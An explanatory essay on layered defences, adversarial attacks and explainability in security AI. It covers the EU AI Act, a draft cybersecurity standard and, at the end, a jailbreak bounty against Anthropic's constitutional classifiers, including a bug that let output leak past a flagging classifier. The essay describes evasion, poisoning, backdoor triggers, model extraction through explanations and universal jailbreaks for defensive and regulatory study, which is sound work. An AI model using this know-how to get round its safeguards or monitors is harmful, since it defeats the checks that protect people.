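# Defence in depth, adversarial resistance and explainability in security-focused AI systems

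## What defence in depth, adversarial resistance and explainability mean

A security-focused AI system is one that detects, blocks or judges behaviour that people have reason to disguise or manipulate. Spam filters, malware scanners and fraud detectors are the oldest examples. Credit-scoring models, face-matching gates at borders and the filters companies put around chatbots also qualify. A weather model does not qualify, because the weather does not react to the forecast.

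Machine learning usually assumes that people won't change the data in response to the model. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) pointed out that this assumption fails in spam, intrusion and fraud detection. People change the data so that the classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) will miss them, and its performance can drop quickly after release as they learn how to beat it.

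Designers of security-focused AI systems commonly face three demands. Defence in depth means protecting a system with several layers, so that if one fails, the others can still protect it. Adversarial resistance is the system's ability to withstand, detect and recover from deliberate attempts to make it fail or leak. Explainability is its ability to give reasons for its outputs that suit the person receiving them and reflect how the system works. These ideas developed separately, with defence in depth coming from reactor engineering, adversarial resistance from computer security and explainability from law.

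### Defence in depth

The phrase "defence in depth" comes from the First World War. French and German armies dug deep systems of connected trenches and strong points, so that an enemy who took the front line would still not break through. *Defense in Depth*, a short history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traces how engineers adopted the language. At Hanford, the wartime plutonium site in Washington State, they spoke of "lines of defense": sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling, trained operators, and a last-resort shutdown device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators' lives. The term "defence in depth" seems to have entered nuclear work in 1958. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

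Nuclear engineers later gave the metaphor a definite structure. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out five levels. Good design prevents abnormal operation; control systems catch it when it happens anyway; safety systems contain an accident; accident management limits a severe one; and emergency teams outside the plant deal with any release. Two of the report's rules also apply well to AI. Staff should test the protective equipment periodically while the plant is in service, and having several defences does not justify running the plant without one of them.

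Several layers protect better than one only if they do not fail together. Drouin (2016), in *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*, uses pumps to distinguish three properties. Redundancy means having more than one pump, independence means giving each pump its own piping and compartment, and diversity means driving one with a motor and another with steam. Fukushima's power sources were redundant but not independent. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) recount in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* how one tsunami disabled the external power lines, the emergency generators and several backup batteries, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

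Redundancy alone adds very little protection to an AI system. A second pump helps because pumps break at different times, but two copies of the same model give the same wrong answer to the same input. Two different models may not do much better, because an input built to fool one classifier often fools another trained for the same task. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the standard taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, call this transferability and report that it happens partly because different models learn overlapping boundaries between categories. They also warn that a model which takes in several kinds of data, such as images and text, can still be defeated by an attack on only one of them. A designer who wants diversity therefore needs layers that differ in kind, such as a cryptographic check, a neural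 network, an access rule and a person.

Layers can also share a weakness if they all depend on the same response. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* points out that the barriers protecting a site, however many there are, all serve to detect or delay intruders, which is useless unless somebody responds. An AI system has the same problem if four separate alarms all rely on one overworked operator.

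Unlike a tsunami hitting a reactor, an attacker trying to get past a spam filter looks for the weakest layer and keeps trying until an input passes all of them. Multiplying the miss rates of the separate layers is therefore not enough to find the joint miss rate (the share of attacks that pass every layer).

The term "defence in depth" is also used loosely. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) found that even nuclear regulators had not always used it consistently. In cybersecurity, as Ee and colleagues show, some practitioners sort protections into physical, technical and administrative ones, while others picture rings around a network. A buyer therefore learns little from a claim of "defence in depth" unless the designer has listed the layers, stated which failure each is meant to catch, and tested each with the others switched off.

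### Adversarial resistance

Research on deliberate attacks against trained models began in earnest with spam. Spammers padded their messages with words typical of honest mail, and Dalvi and colleagues worked out the spammer's best strategy, assuming the spammer knew the filter perfectly. A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic and asked how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier from its answers to attack it. They found efficient ways to do this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, and demonstrated them on real spam data.

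Research on adversarial resistance grew quickly after 2013, when two research groups independently found a general method for fooling neural networks and simpler models. They used the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each input, to find the most damaging change. In an image, that change could be too small for a person to see.

This kind of attack is evasion: altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it. Researchers usually state it with a budget. Given a model f, an input x and a budget ε, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

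f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with the size of δ at most ε.

For images, ε may cap how much any single pixel can change. Malware needs a different constraint because the altered program still has to run.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the training data or a component of the model so that the trained model misbehaves. In a backdoor attack, the model works normally until a trigger chosen by the attacker appears. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used ordinary sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition.

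Two other families of attack aim to obtain information. In model extraction, the attacker uses a model's outputs to build a working copy of it. Even an inexact copy lets the attacker test evasion attacks in private, and because of transferability, those that fool the copy often fool the original too. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a given record was in the training data. Training reduces a model's error on the examples it trains on, so the simplest method looks for an unusually low error on the record, which suggests that it was among them. If the training data came from patients with a rare disease, learning that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

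To call a system robust, one must specify the attacker it resists. A threat model does this by describing what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Vassilev and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge into white-box (everything about the model and its training), black-box (little or nothing beyond the ability to send queries and read answers) and the grey range in between. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of web-browsing AI agents that encounter pop-ups with a concealed malicious purpose, is a good example of the precision required, because readers can tell exactly which attackers its results cover. Its stronger attacker knows the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, has no access to its weights (the numbers that the model learned in training), and may query the defended agent for up to ten rounds.

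The assumption that the attacker knows the defence predates machine learning. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy has the whole mechanism but not the key. An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence it faces, and experience has shown that defences should be judged against such attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe one study in which attacks got past 10 methods for detecting manipulated inputs and another in which they circumvented 13 defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks fully or substantially defeated 12 defences of language models.

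Kerckhoffs's rule fits trained models only roughly. A cipher has a short, secret key that is easy to replace, but a model has no close equivalent. Many products keep the model's weights secret, but replacing them means retraining, and a thief can approximate them from the model's outputs. Widely used learning algorithms also lack general security proofs like those for some cryptography. Designers are left with a written threat model, tests by people who know the defence and are trying to break it, and a plan for noticing and repairing a break when it happens.

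### Explainability

The demand for explanations came from people affected by decisions. Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to tell applicants why they were refused, and since 2018 European data protection law has entitled people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. When lenders scored applicants with a short list of points, they could read the reasons off the list, but they can't read them off the millions of weights in a neural network.

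Engineers had their own reason for wanting explainability, since a model can be highly accurate on a convenient set of photographs while relying on a useless rule. Ee and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which researchers showed graduate students a model that could apparently tell wolves from huskies. The model actually classified an image as a wolf whenever there was snow in the background, and fewer than half of the students worked this out.

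A good explanation must be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model actually computed. A convincing story about the wolf's ears fails if the model didn't use the ears. One rough check is to change the feature the explanation names as decisive and see whether the output changes. The explanation must also be understandable to its reader. A developer looking for faults can use pages of numbers, but an operator with a queue of cases needs to know within seconds what to do next. The affected person needs to know what counted against them and whether they can correct or contest it. An auditor has to judge thousands of decisions together and check whether the explanations given to everyone else were true.

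Two kinds of explanation are common in this subject. Feature attribution scores each input feature by its influence on the output. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision.

An invented example shows how they work. An airport gate compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport. Its matcher, far simpler than a real one, rates three things from 0 to 1: how similar the faces are, how squarely the traveller faces the camera, and how good the lighting is. It multiplies these ratings by 50, 30 and 20 respectively, adds the results, and opens the gate at 70 points or more. One traveller scores 67, so the gate stays shut.

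| Feature | Weight | Average admitted traveller | This traveller | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −15 |
| Pose | 30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Lighting | 20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −6 |
| Score | | 88 | 67 | −21 |

Each attribution is the weight multiplied by the gap between this traveller's rating and the average rating. The attributions add up to −21, the full difference between 88 and 67. SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features can be added, gives exactly these numbers for a weighted sum. Gradients would instead give 50, 30 and 20 for every traveller, because they measure how fast the score rises with each rating. LIME, another common method, makes many small changes to the input, records the model's outputs and fits a weighted sum to them, so here it would recover the same weights.

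A counterfactual explanation is shorter. If the lighting had been 0.65 instead of 0.50, the score would have been 70 and the gate would have opened. A similarity of 0.66 or a perfect pose would also have opened the gate. All three explanations are faithful, but a traveller can step into better light and can do little to change their similarity score.

### The three principles at an airport gate

The matcher would be only one layer of a sensible gate. A fuller design might look like this.

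| Layer | What it is there to stop | How to test it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check on the passport chip | Forged passports and swapped photographs | Present chips with altered data |
| Liveness check | Masks, printed photographs, screens | Present masks and recordings |
| Face matcher | A stranger with somebody else's passport | Send lookalikes, with and without disguises |
| Limit of two attempts | Repeated probing | Keep trying after two failures |
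| Border officer | Whatever the machines doubt | Plant test cases among real ones |

People have attacked face recognition systems in practice. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks that several US states relied on for unemployment claims. People wore masks or submitted deepfakes and pictures of others. Prosecutors later said a New Jersey man had used wigs to verify fake driving licences. Researchers have also printed patterned spectacle frames that make a face recognition system mistake the wearer for another person.

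A plausible threat model for the gate follows from this. The attacker wants to enter under another identity, knows which matcher the airport bought, and has practised on a similar one. They can borrow a genuine passport from somebody who looks a little like them and wear patterned frames, but they cannot alter the chip.

The five layers give little protection against this attacker. The passport is genuine and the face is live, so the chip and liveness checks both pass. If the frames defeat the matcher at the first attempt, the limit on attempts never applies. The officer sees only the travellers whom the machines flag, and they don't flag this one, so a single evasion defeats both the matcher and the human check behind it. The airport could cheaply make the human check less dependent on the matcher by sending a random share of travellers to the officer, whatever their score. It should also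 let its testers practise on the real matcher, since the attacker has practised on something close to it.

When the gate stops somebody, the officer needs to know which layer stopped them and roughly why. For example, the chip may be valid and the face live, but the match weak and the lighting poor. That is enough reason to look at the face again before calling a document expert. The officer should also know how often the matcher is wrong, or the officer, who is the human layer, will get into the habit of agreeing with the screen.

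The traveller needs a less detailed and more practical explanation. It should say that the gate could not confirm the match, that they can face the camera in better light or go to the desk, and how they can complain if this keeps happening. It can leave out the score, the weights and the threshold.

The auditor should see all of those, along with the logs, the attack test results and the error rates for travellers of different ages and skin colours, under a duty of confidentiality. Otherwise nobody outside the airport could check whether "poor lighting" was the true reason.

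### Why the principles could help one another, and why they could clash

The explanation exposes a serious flaw in the example matcher. Perfect pose and lighting are together worth 50 points, so somebody with both needs only 20 more, or a similarity of 0.40. An impostor who stands up straight in good light can therefore get in with a face less like the photograph than the face of the honest traveller the gate turned away at 0.60. A developer who looks at the weights will see this at once and require a minimum similarity. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the strong claim that defences cannot generalise to new attacks without an understanding of what causes a vulnerability.

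Explanations could support the layers. An officer who knows why the gate stayed shut can add their own judgement, and a record of what each layer caught shows the airport where its protection is weak. The layers could also make explanations safer to give. If a capable officer and random checks back up the matcher, the airport can tell travellers more about how it works, because an attacker who learns to beat the matcher must still get past the other layers.

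But an impostor can do the same arithmetic as the developer. Suppose the gate displayed its attributions along with the ratings behind them. If a traveller fell 0.30 short of the average on similarity and lost 15 points, the weight for similarity must be 50. If the same shortfall on lighting lost the traveller 6 points, the weight for lighting must be 20. A few such displays would reveal the whole model, and a display of counterfactuals would reveal the threshold. The impostor could thus use the explanations for model extraction, and the better they reflected the model, the better the copy would be. More layers can also make a decision harder to explain, since the reason a traveller was stopped may involve three machines and a person. Vassilev and colleagues list explainability and adversarial robustness among the properties that trade off against each other, and doubt that a designer can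 maximise all of them at once.

Kerckhoffs's rule is a reason to distrust secrecy as a defence. A gate that is safe only while nobody knows how it works will stop being safe when an employee leaves or a supplier sells the same model elsewhere. But the rule does not require an airport to publish its model's weights. The message "Please try again in better light" gives an impostor almost no useful information, while the full table would let them through the gate unless another layer of defence stopped them.

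## The EU AI Act and its draft cybersecurity standard

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, turns all three principles into legal duties for certain AI systems. The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and places few duties or none on most others. High-risk systems fall between these two groups, and companies may sell them only if the systems meet a list of requirements.

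A system can count as high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, already regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I to the Act, such as a medical device or a toy. Or its intended use may appear in Annex III, which includes credit scoring, recruitment, exam marking and parts of policing and border control. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it, such as a bank that buys a scoring model.

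In its public overview, *AI Act*, the European Commission justifies the law partly on the grounds that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision. This makes it hard to judge whether an employer or a benefits office has treated somebody unfairly.

### What the Act requires of a high-risk system

The Act's main provision on security is *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, which does not use the phrase "defence in depth". The closest equivalent is in paragraph 4, which allows providers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Redundancy is therefore optional, and the paragraph concerns unintentional errors, faults and inconsistencies. A provider could offer a second copy of the same model as redundancy, which would help if a server failed but not against evasion attacks.

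Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to withstand unauthorised outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning (the corruption of ready-made components used in training), evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. This requirement is closer to defence in depth than the sentence on redundancy is. Like the five levels used in nuclear engineering, it covers detecting problems and limiting the damage when prevention fails.

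The Act first addresses explainability in *Article 13*, which requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use them appropriately. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text, adds human oversight to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the other requirements. Human oversight is therefore the last layer of defence. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the other requirements as risk management, data governance, documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

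Providers must enable that person to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and override it or stop the system. The person must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a wanted face out of a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

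Articles 13 and 14 make explanation part of the defence, because an overseer who cannot interpret an output is unlikely to notice when something is wrong with it. But human oversight is a weak defence against evasion. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a legal analysis of Article 15, that attackers often alter inputs in ways that human overseers find difficult or impossible to detect.

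*Article 86*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets a person demand from a deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on an Annex III system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not mention weights, scores or thresholds. The deployer may know little about a model it bought, so in practice its explanation can only be as good as the information the provider supplied under Article 13.

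Authorities have access to the most information under the Act. Providers must draw up technical documentation detailed enough for authorities to check compliance, and bodies that enforce fundamental rights can obtain it through the national market surveillance authority. The Act gives different people different amounts of information, as the airport did with its officer, traveller and auditor.

| Who receives it | Provision | What they receive |
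|---|---|---|
| Deployer and overseers | Articles 13 and 14 | Interpretable outputs, the system's limits, instructions for use |
| Affected person | Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Authorities | Articles 11 and 77 | Technical documentation |

Of these, the instructions for use look the most exposed to attackers. They must describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the system's cybersecurity. Deployers need that information to use the product safely, but an attacker who buys the product, or works for someone who did, can read it too.

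### Security systems that fall outside these duties

Many security-focused AI systems fall outside these requirements. Annex III has no entry for spam filters or malware scanners. Point 5(b) covers systems that assess creditworthiness or set credit scores, so a bank's lending model is high-risk. But it expressly excepts systems that detect financial fraud, such as a model that flags payments made with stolen cards.

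The fraud exception is narrower than it may sound, because it belongs to the entry on credit. Annex III separately lists systems with which public authorities decide whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. An authority that uses a model to look for benefit fraud could not safely assume that it is exempt. (The Dutch court that ruled in 2020 against a secret risk model of this kind relied on human rights law, since the Act did not yet exist.)

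The airport gate, which compares one traveller with one passport, probably falls outside the high-risk category too, although a successful attack on it lets somebody cross a border under another name. Annex III classes remote biometric identification as high-risk, including cameras that search a crowd for faces on a watchlist, but it excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that somebody is who they claim to be. Its entry on border control also excludes the verification of travel documents.

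Cybersecurity tools have their own exemption, but it is less certain than it appears. Annex III makes the safety components of critical infrastructure high-risk, and Recital 55 adds that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. Under the recital, an AI system that looks for intruders in a waterworks' computer network would be exempt. But the Act's definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety, and an undetected intruder in a waterworks could do that. In July 2026 lawmakers restated this point for AI systems in a new Article 6(1b). Nolte and colleagues explain that the EU's court has given recitals great weight but that they are not strictly binding, so the provider of such a detector would be unwise to rely on Recital 55 alone.

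The exception in Article 86 removes the right under the Act to an explanation for people affected by decisions based on AI systems that serve as safety components of critical infrastructure. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, lists this infrastructure as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers must still secure these systems and make them interpretable to their operators.

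This is the clearest place where the Act separates resistance to attack from explanation to the public. For financial fraud detection, however, lawmakers dropped both requirements. A company that sells fraud detectors has no duty under Article 15 to test them against attackers, even though the product exists because of attackers. It still has strong commercial reasons to test them, and other laws may require its customers to do so. The Act also leaves data protection law unchanged, so someone whose bank automatically blocks their account may still be entitled to an explanation under that law.

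### Whether outer layers can make up for a weak model

Researchers cannot yet secure trained models reliably, which raises the question of how anybody could comply with Article 15. The European Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, offered an answer in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), published while the Act was still a proposal.

Its argument starts from the difference between an AI system and a model, which is an essential component of a system but not a system by itself. The cybersecurity requirement applies to the system as a whole, not directly to its internal components. A provider should therefore assess the risks of the whole design, and may reduce them with measures outside the model. If those measures are good enough, the system can comply even though its model alone remains easy to fool.

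In credit scoring, for example, a small change in an applicant's stated income might flip a model's decision from refusal to approval. Making the model less sensitive may be difficult, but the lender can check the income against payslips or tax records. This makes the attack much harder, because the attacker must also forge a document, even though the model itself is no more robust.

The Joint Research Centre also warned that compliance with the requirement may not be feasible for some high-risk systems that use emerging AI technologies. The watchlist camera may be one of them. A person walking through a station presents no passport chip and makes no statement that anybody could check. The outer layers can catch a false match, but if the model misses somebody, for example because of patterned spectacles, no alarm sounds and the two human verifiers never see the case.

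I find the argument sound as a reading of the law, but it puts a heavy burden on testing.

Nolte and colleagues agree that the duty concerns the whole system, and conclude that providers must assess each component individually and then aggregate the results. Aggregation is difficult because tests of separate components don't show whether the layers miss the same attacks. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks when tested alone. One attack in a thousand gets past all three if their failures are independent, but one in ten does if every layer misses the same attacks. A provider that relies on outer layers therefore has to test the assembled system by attacking it.

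### The draft standard

The Act sets goals and leaves the technical detail to standards. If the Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The candidate for Article 15(5) is *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC.

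The core of the draft is Clause 10, which covers each of the five families of attack or weakness from Article 15 under the same five headings.

| | Prevent | Detect | Respond | Resolve | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Model poisoning | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Evasion | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Confidentiality attacks | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Model flaws | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

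The draft standard groups threats to generative models, including language models, under one further heading. It defines detection as identifying an attack or an attempted attack during training, deployment or operation. A control limits, contains or manages the consequences over time, so that the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk. For a poisoned fraud model, detection might mean noticing a jump in approvals from one region, and control might mean capping the size of the payments the model can approve by itself.

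The grid makes it harder for a provider to devote all its resources to prevention, but it does not ensure that the measures are independent. One monitoring tool could fill the "detect" column for all five rows, and an attacker who disabled it would leave the provider unable to detect any kind of attack.

A provider assesses the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks before choosing measures. Testing follows in clause 11, which has separate headings for poisoning, adversarial and confidentiality tests, composite and red-team testing (in which testers play the attacker), and acceptance criteria. Attacker knowledge has its own heading under adversarial testing. If the system provides explanations, tests should assume the attacker has collected some of them, since real attackers will.

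CEN-CENELEC define an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation compared with a typical one, which excludes the wigs and masks that people have used against face checks. The draft defines model evasion more broadly, to cover any attack that can alter the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. A tester who used only the narrower definition would miss the attacks that are easiest to carry out.

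The draft standard states that eliminating all cybersecurity risks is impossible and that it offers no guarantee against every attack. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This leaves room for the Joint Research Centre's outer layers. However, the draft covers only security problems specific to AI, not conventional cybersecurity. If a provider protects a weak model mainly with conventional access controls, following the draft will not by itself show that those controls are adequate.

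### Confidentiality attacks on a system that must explain itself

The draft's row on confidentiality attacks bears on the right to an explanation. CEN-CENELEC define these attacks as compromising an AI system's confidentiality, for instance by extracting, inferring or reconstructing sensitive information about training data, model parameters or proprietary behaviour. Model extraction and membership inference are examples. CEN-CENELEC add in a note that such attacks exploit observable outputs, responses or interfaces. An explanation is an observable output, so these attacks could exploit it too.

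The draft also borrows a general definition of confidentiality, under which information must not reach unauthorised people. A refused applicant is authorised to receive an explanation under Article 86, so disclosing it to them is not a breach. But if a fraud ring collects explanations from 500 applications and uses them to reconstruct the lender's model, the reconstruction fits the definition of a confidentiality attack, even though each explanation went to the person entitled to it. A lender therefore has to consider what its explanations reveal in combination as well as individually.

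Here is how an invented lender might fill in the row.

| Measure | What the lender does | What happens to explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Gives the main reasons in words, without scores or weights | Each one reveals less about the model |
| Detect | Looks for groups of applications that differ in one field at a time | Ordinary applicants notice nothing |
| Respond | Sends suspicious applications to a member of staff | They arrive later, from a person |
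| Resolve | Retrains the model on different features | Old ones no longer describe the model |
| Control | Checks income and debts against outside records | Knowing the model helps an attacker less |

The "respond" cell is difficult because a lender whose model is being copied through its outputs cannot simply switch them off for everyone it refuses. Those people keep their right to an explanation during an attack. Article 86 allows exceptions, but they must follow from EU or national law, so a deployer cannot create its own. The draft standard does not provide an exception either, and its drafters state that it does not replace requirements on human oversight or fundamental rights.

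An explanation can more easily satisfy "prevent" if it is specific about the applicant and vague about the model. "We refused you mainly because of your income, which we recorded as €1,900 a month" lets the applicant correct a wrong figure but reveals little about how much weight the model gives to income. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The €1,900 message does this if the lender's data are wrong, but not if the data are right and the model treats a whole group of applicants unfairly, because no applicant could see that from their own case. Detecting such unfairness requires an authority with access to the documentation and to many decisions.

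Article 86 might not apply to such a lender, because it covers only cases where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes this to mean that data protection law comes first, including its rules on fully automated decisions. The EU's highest court has ruled on what those rules require of a credit-scoring company. On AlgoSoc's reading, Article 86 would matter mainly where a person decides with a model's help.

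Standards for the explanations themselves are less advanced. A companion draft, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, covers logging and documentation but has no chapter on transparency or human oversight. It would require systems to record events automatically, so that an authority or provider can later reconstruct how the system was working. Where the possible harm is irreversible, providers would have to keep the logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. These requirements would help an investigator, but the draft does not specify what a lender should write to an applicant.

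### Criticism of Article 15

Nolte and colleagues object first to how the AI Act separates robustness from cybersecurity. Article 15 treats unintended failures as robustness problems and deliberate attacks as cybersecurity problems. The EU's older Cybersecurity Act includes both under cybersecurity, and a certificate under that law can count towards compliance with Article 15. A provider may therefore use a certificate based on the broader definition of cybersecurity to help show compliance with a law that uses the narrower one.

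They also find the required level of protection unclear. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" against faults, but only "resilient" against attacks. They suggest the difference may be deliberate, because providers control their own errors better than they control attackers. That reasoning suits an exam-marking system that few people attack, but it suits a watchlist camera poorly, because the provider should expect people on the list to try to defeat it.

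Measurement is another problem. Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout the lifecycle but doesn't define "consistent" or "lifecycle". Researchers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy between clean and altered data, so the result depends on the accuracy metric, which the Act lets the provider choose. For example, if a detector screens 990 honest users and 10 attackers, an attack that lets all 10 through lowers overall accuracy by at most one percentage point, but may lower the share of attackers caught from 100% to zero.

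The Act also separates "system vulnerabilities" from "AI specific vulnerabilities" but defines neither. Nolte and colleagues propose treating a vulnerability as specific to AI if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with handwritten rules. This test works well for membership inference, since handwritten rules have no training data to leak. But a lender that fully explained its credit scorecard would reveal it whether the scorecard was handwritten or a trained model, so by this test the leak is not specific to AI. Article 15, however, lists confidentiality attacks among the AI-specific vulnerabilities. The test seems too narrow for this case, though it does show that the conflict between explanation and secrecy is older than machine learning.

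The draft standard came a year later and is the closest thing to a reply to the three critics. It defines several kinds of attack that the Act only names, requires a process for identifying vulnerabilities, and sets out specific measures for "model flaws", a term the critics call vague. It still separates accidents from attacks, because its definition of cybersecurity covers only malicious third parties. Lawmakers have meanwhile added another route to compliance. Under a new Article 42(3), a high-risk system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

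### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the standards, which the Commission had originally requested by April 2025, were late. In July 2026 the EU therefore postponed the rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I.

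Those dates are fixed, so the duties will apply whether or not *prEN 18282* is ready. The Commission had wanted to tie the dates to the completion of the standards, but lawmakers dropped the idea, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul Weiss. DIN (2026), the German standards body, took public comments on the draft until 15 July 2026, and ISS's *naSRPS EN 18282* (2026), the Serbian catalogue entry, lists 6 July as the close of the formal enquiry. The drafters must then deal with the comments and win approval for a final text before the Commission can give it legal effect. The companion draft on logging went out for enquiry in late May 2026 and is planned for publication on 30 May 2027. If the cybersecurity standard followed a similar schedule, providers would have about six months to apply it.

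The Omnibus postponed the chapter that contains Articles 13 to 15 but not Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date that Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium) gave in *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025). However, under the amended Article 111(2), the Act generally covers high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Every Annex III system now in use predates the new date of December 2027, so Article 86, read literally, is in force but applies to almost nothing. Someone whose bank refuses them a loan this winter would do better to rely on data protection law.

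Article 111(2) also affects security after 2027. If a provider sells even one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but those for private deployers have no final date. This is an ordinary transitional rule for most products, but it gives providers of systems under attack a reason not to fix weaknesses, because a provider that redesigns its model to stop a new attack may become subject to the whole Act, while a competitor that leaves the weakness in place stays exempt.

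## Layered classifiers that guard a language model

A provider that puts outer layers around a weak model has to show that the whole system withstands attack. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has published two detailed accounts of an attempt to show this for jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards and makes it give harmful information.

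*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defends against a narrow threat, a person without expert training who wants help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Such a person needs detailed, correct answers to many questions and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. The paper therefore focuses mainly on universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on the great majority of questions in a field.

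A defence that sometimes fails can still stop an attacker who needs answers at several steps. If the attacker has a 60% chance of a full answer at each of ten necessary steps, and the steps are independent, they get all ten only 0.6% of the time. The true figure would probably be higher, since a jailbreak that works on one step is likely to work on similar ones.

### The first version

Sharma and colleagues placed two classifiers around the model, both language models retrained for the task. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as it is generated, and after each token (a word or part of a word) it estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. The model's own training to refuse dangerous requests is a further layer.

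Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are named after the "constitution" its researchers wrote to train them, a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to acquire restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote thousands of example questions and answers for each category, and the researchers varied these by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known jailbreaks. To cover a new threat, the researchers can edit the list and retrain the classifiers.

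The constitution also makes the system partly explainable. Anyone who reads it can see what the classifiers are supposed to block, but not why they blocked a particular message. Sharma and colleagues published example rules and described the architecture, but left out some details of the method to protect the system.

To test a prototype, Anthropic ran a bounty programme through HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security testers. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. The testers knew how the system was built. For most of the programme they could try a second time after learning which of their answers had counted, which is more help than a real attacker would get. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to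 7,417.

To grade the testers' answers, the researchers had a model without safeguards answer each question and used its answers to generate a list of points that a harmful answer would contain. A tester's answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as many points as the unguarded model's. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. Nine succeeded on more than six, though many of the high-scoring answers were rambling and earned points without being very useful.

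One reported attack at first looked like a complete success. The output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful content, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user afterwards. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this error.

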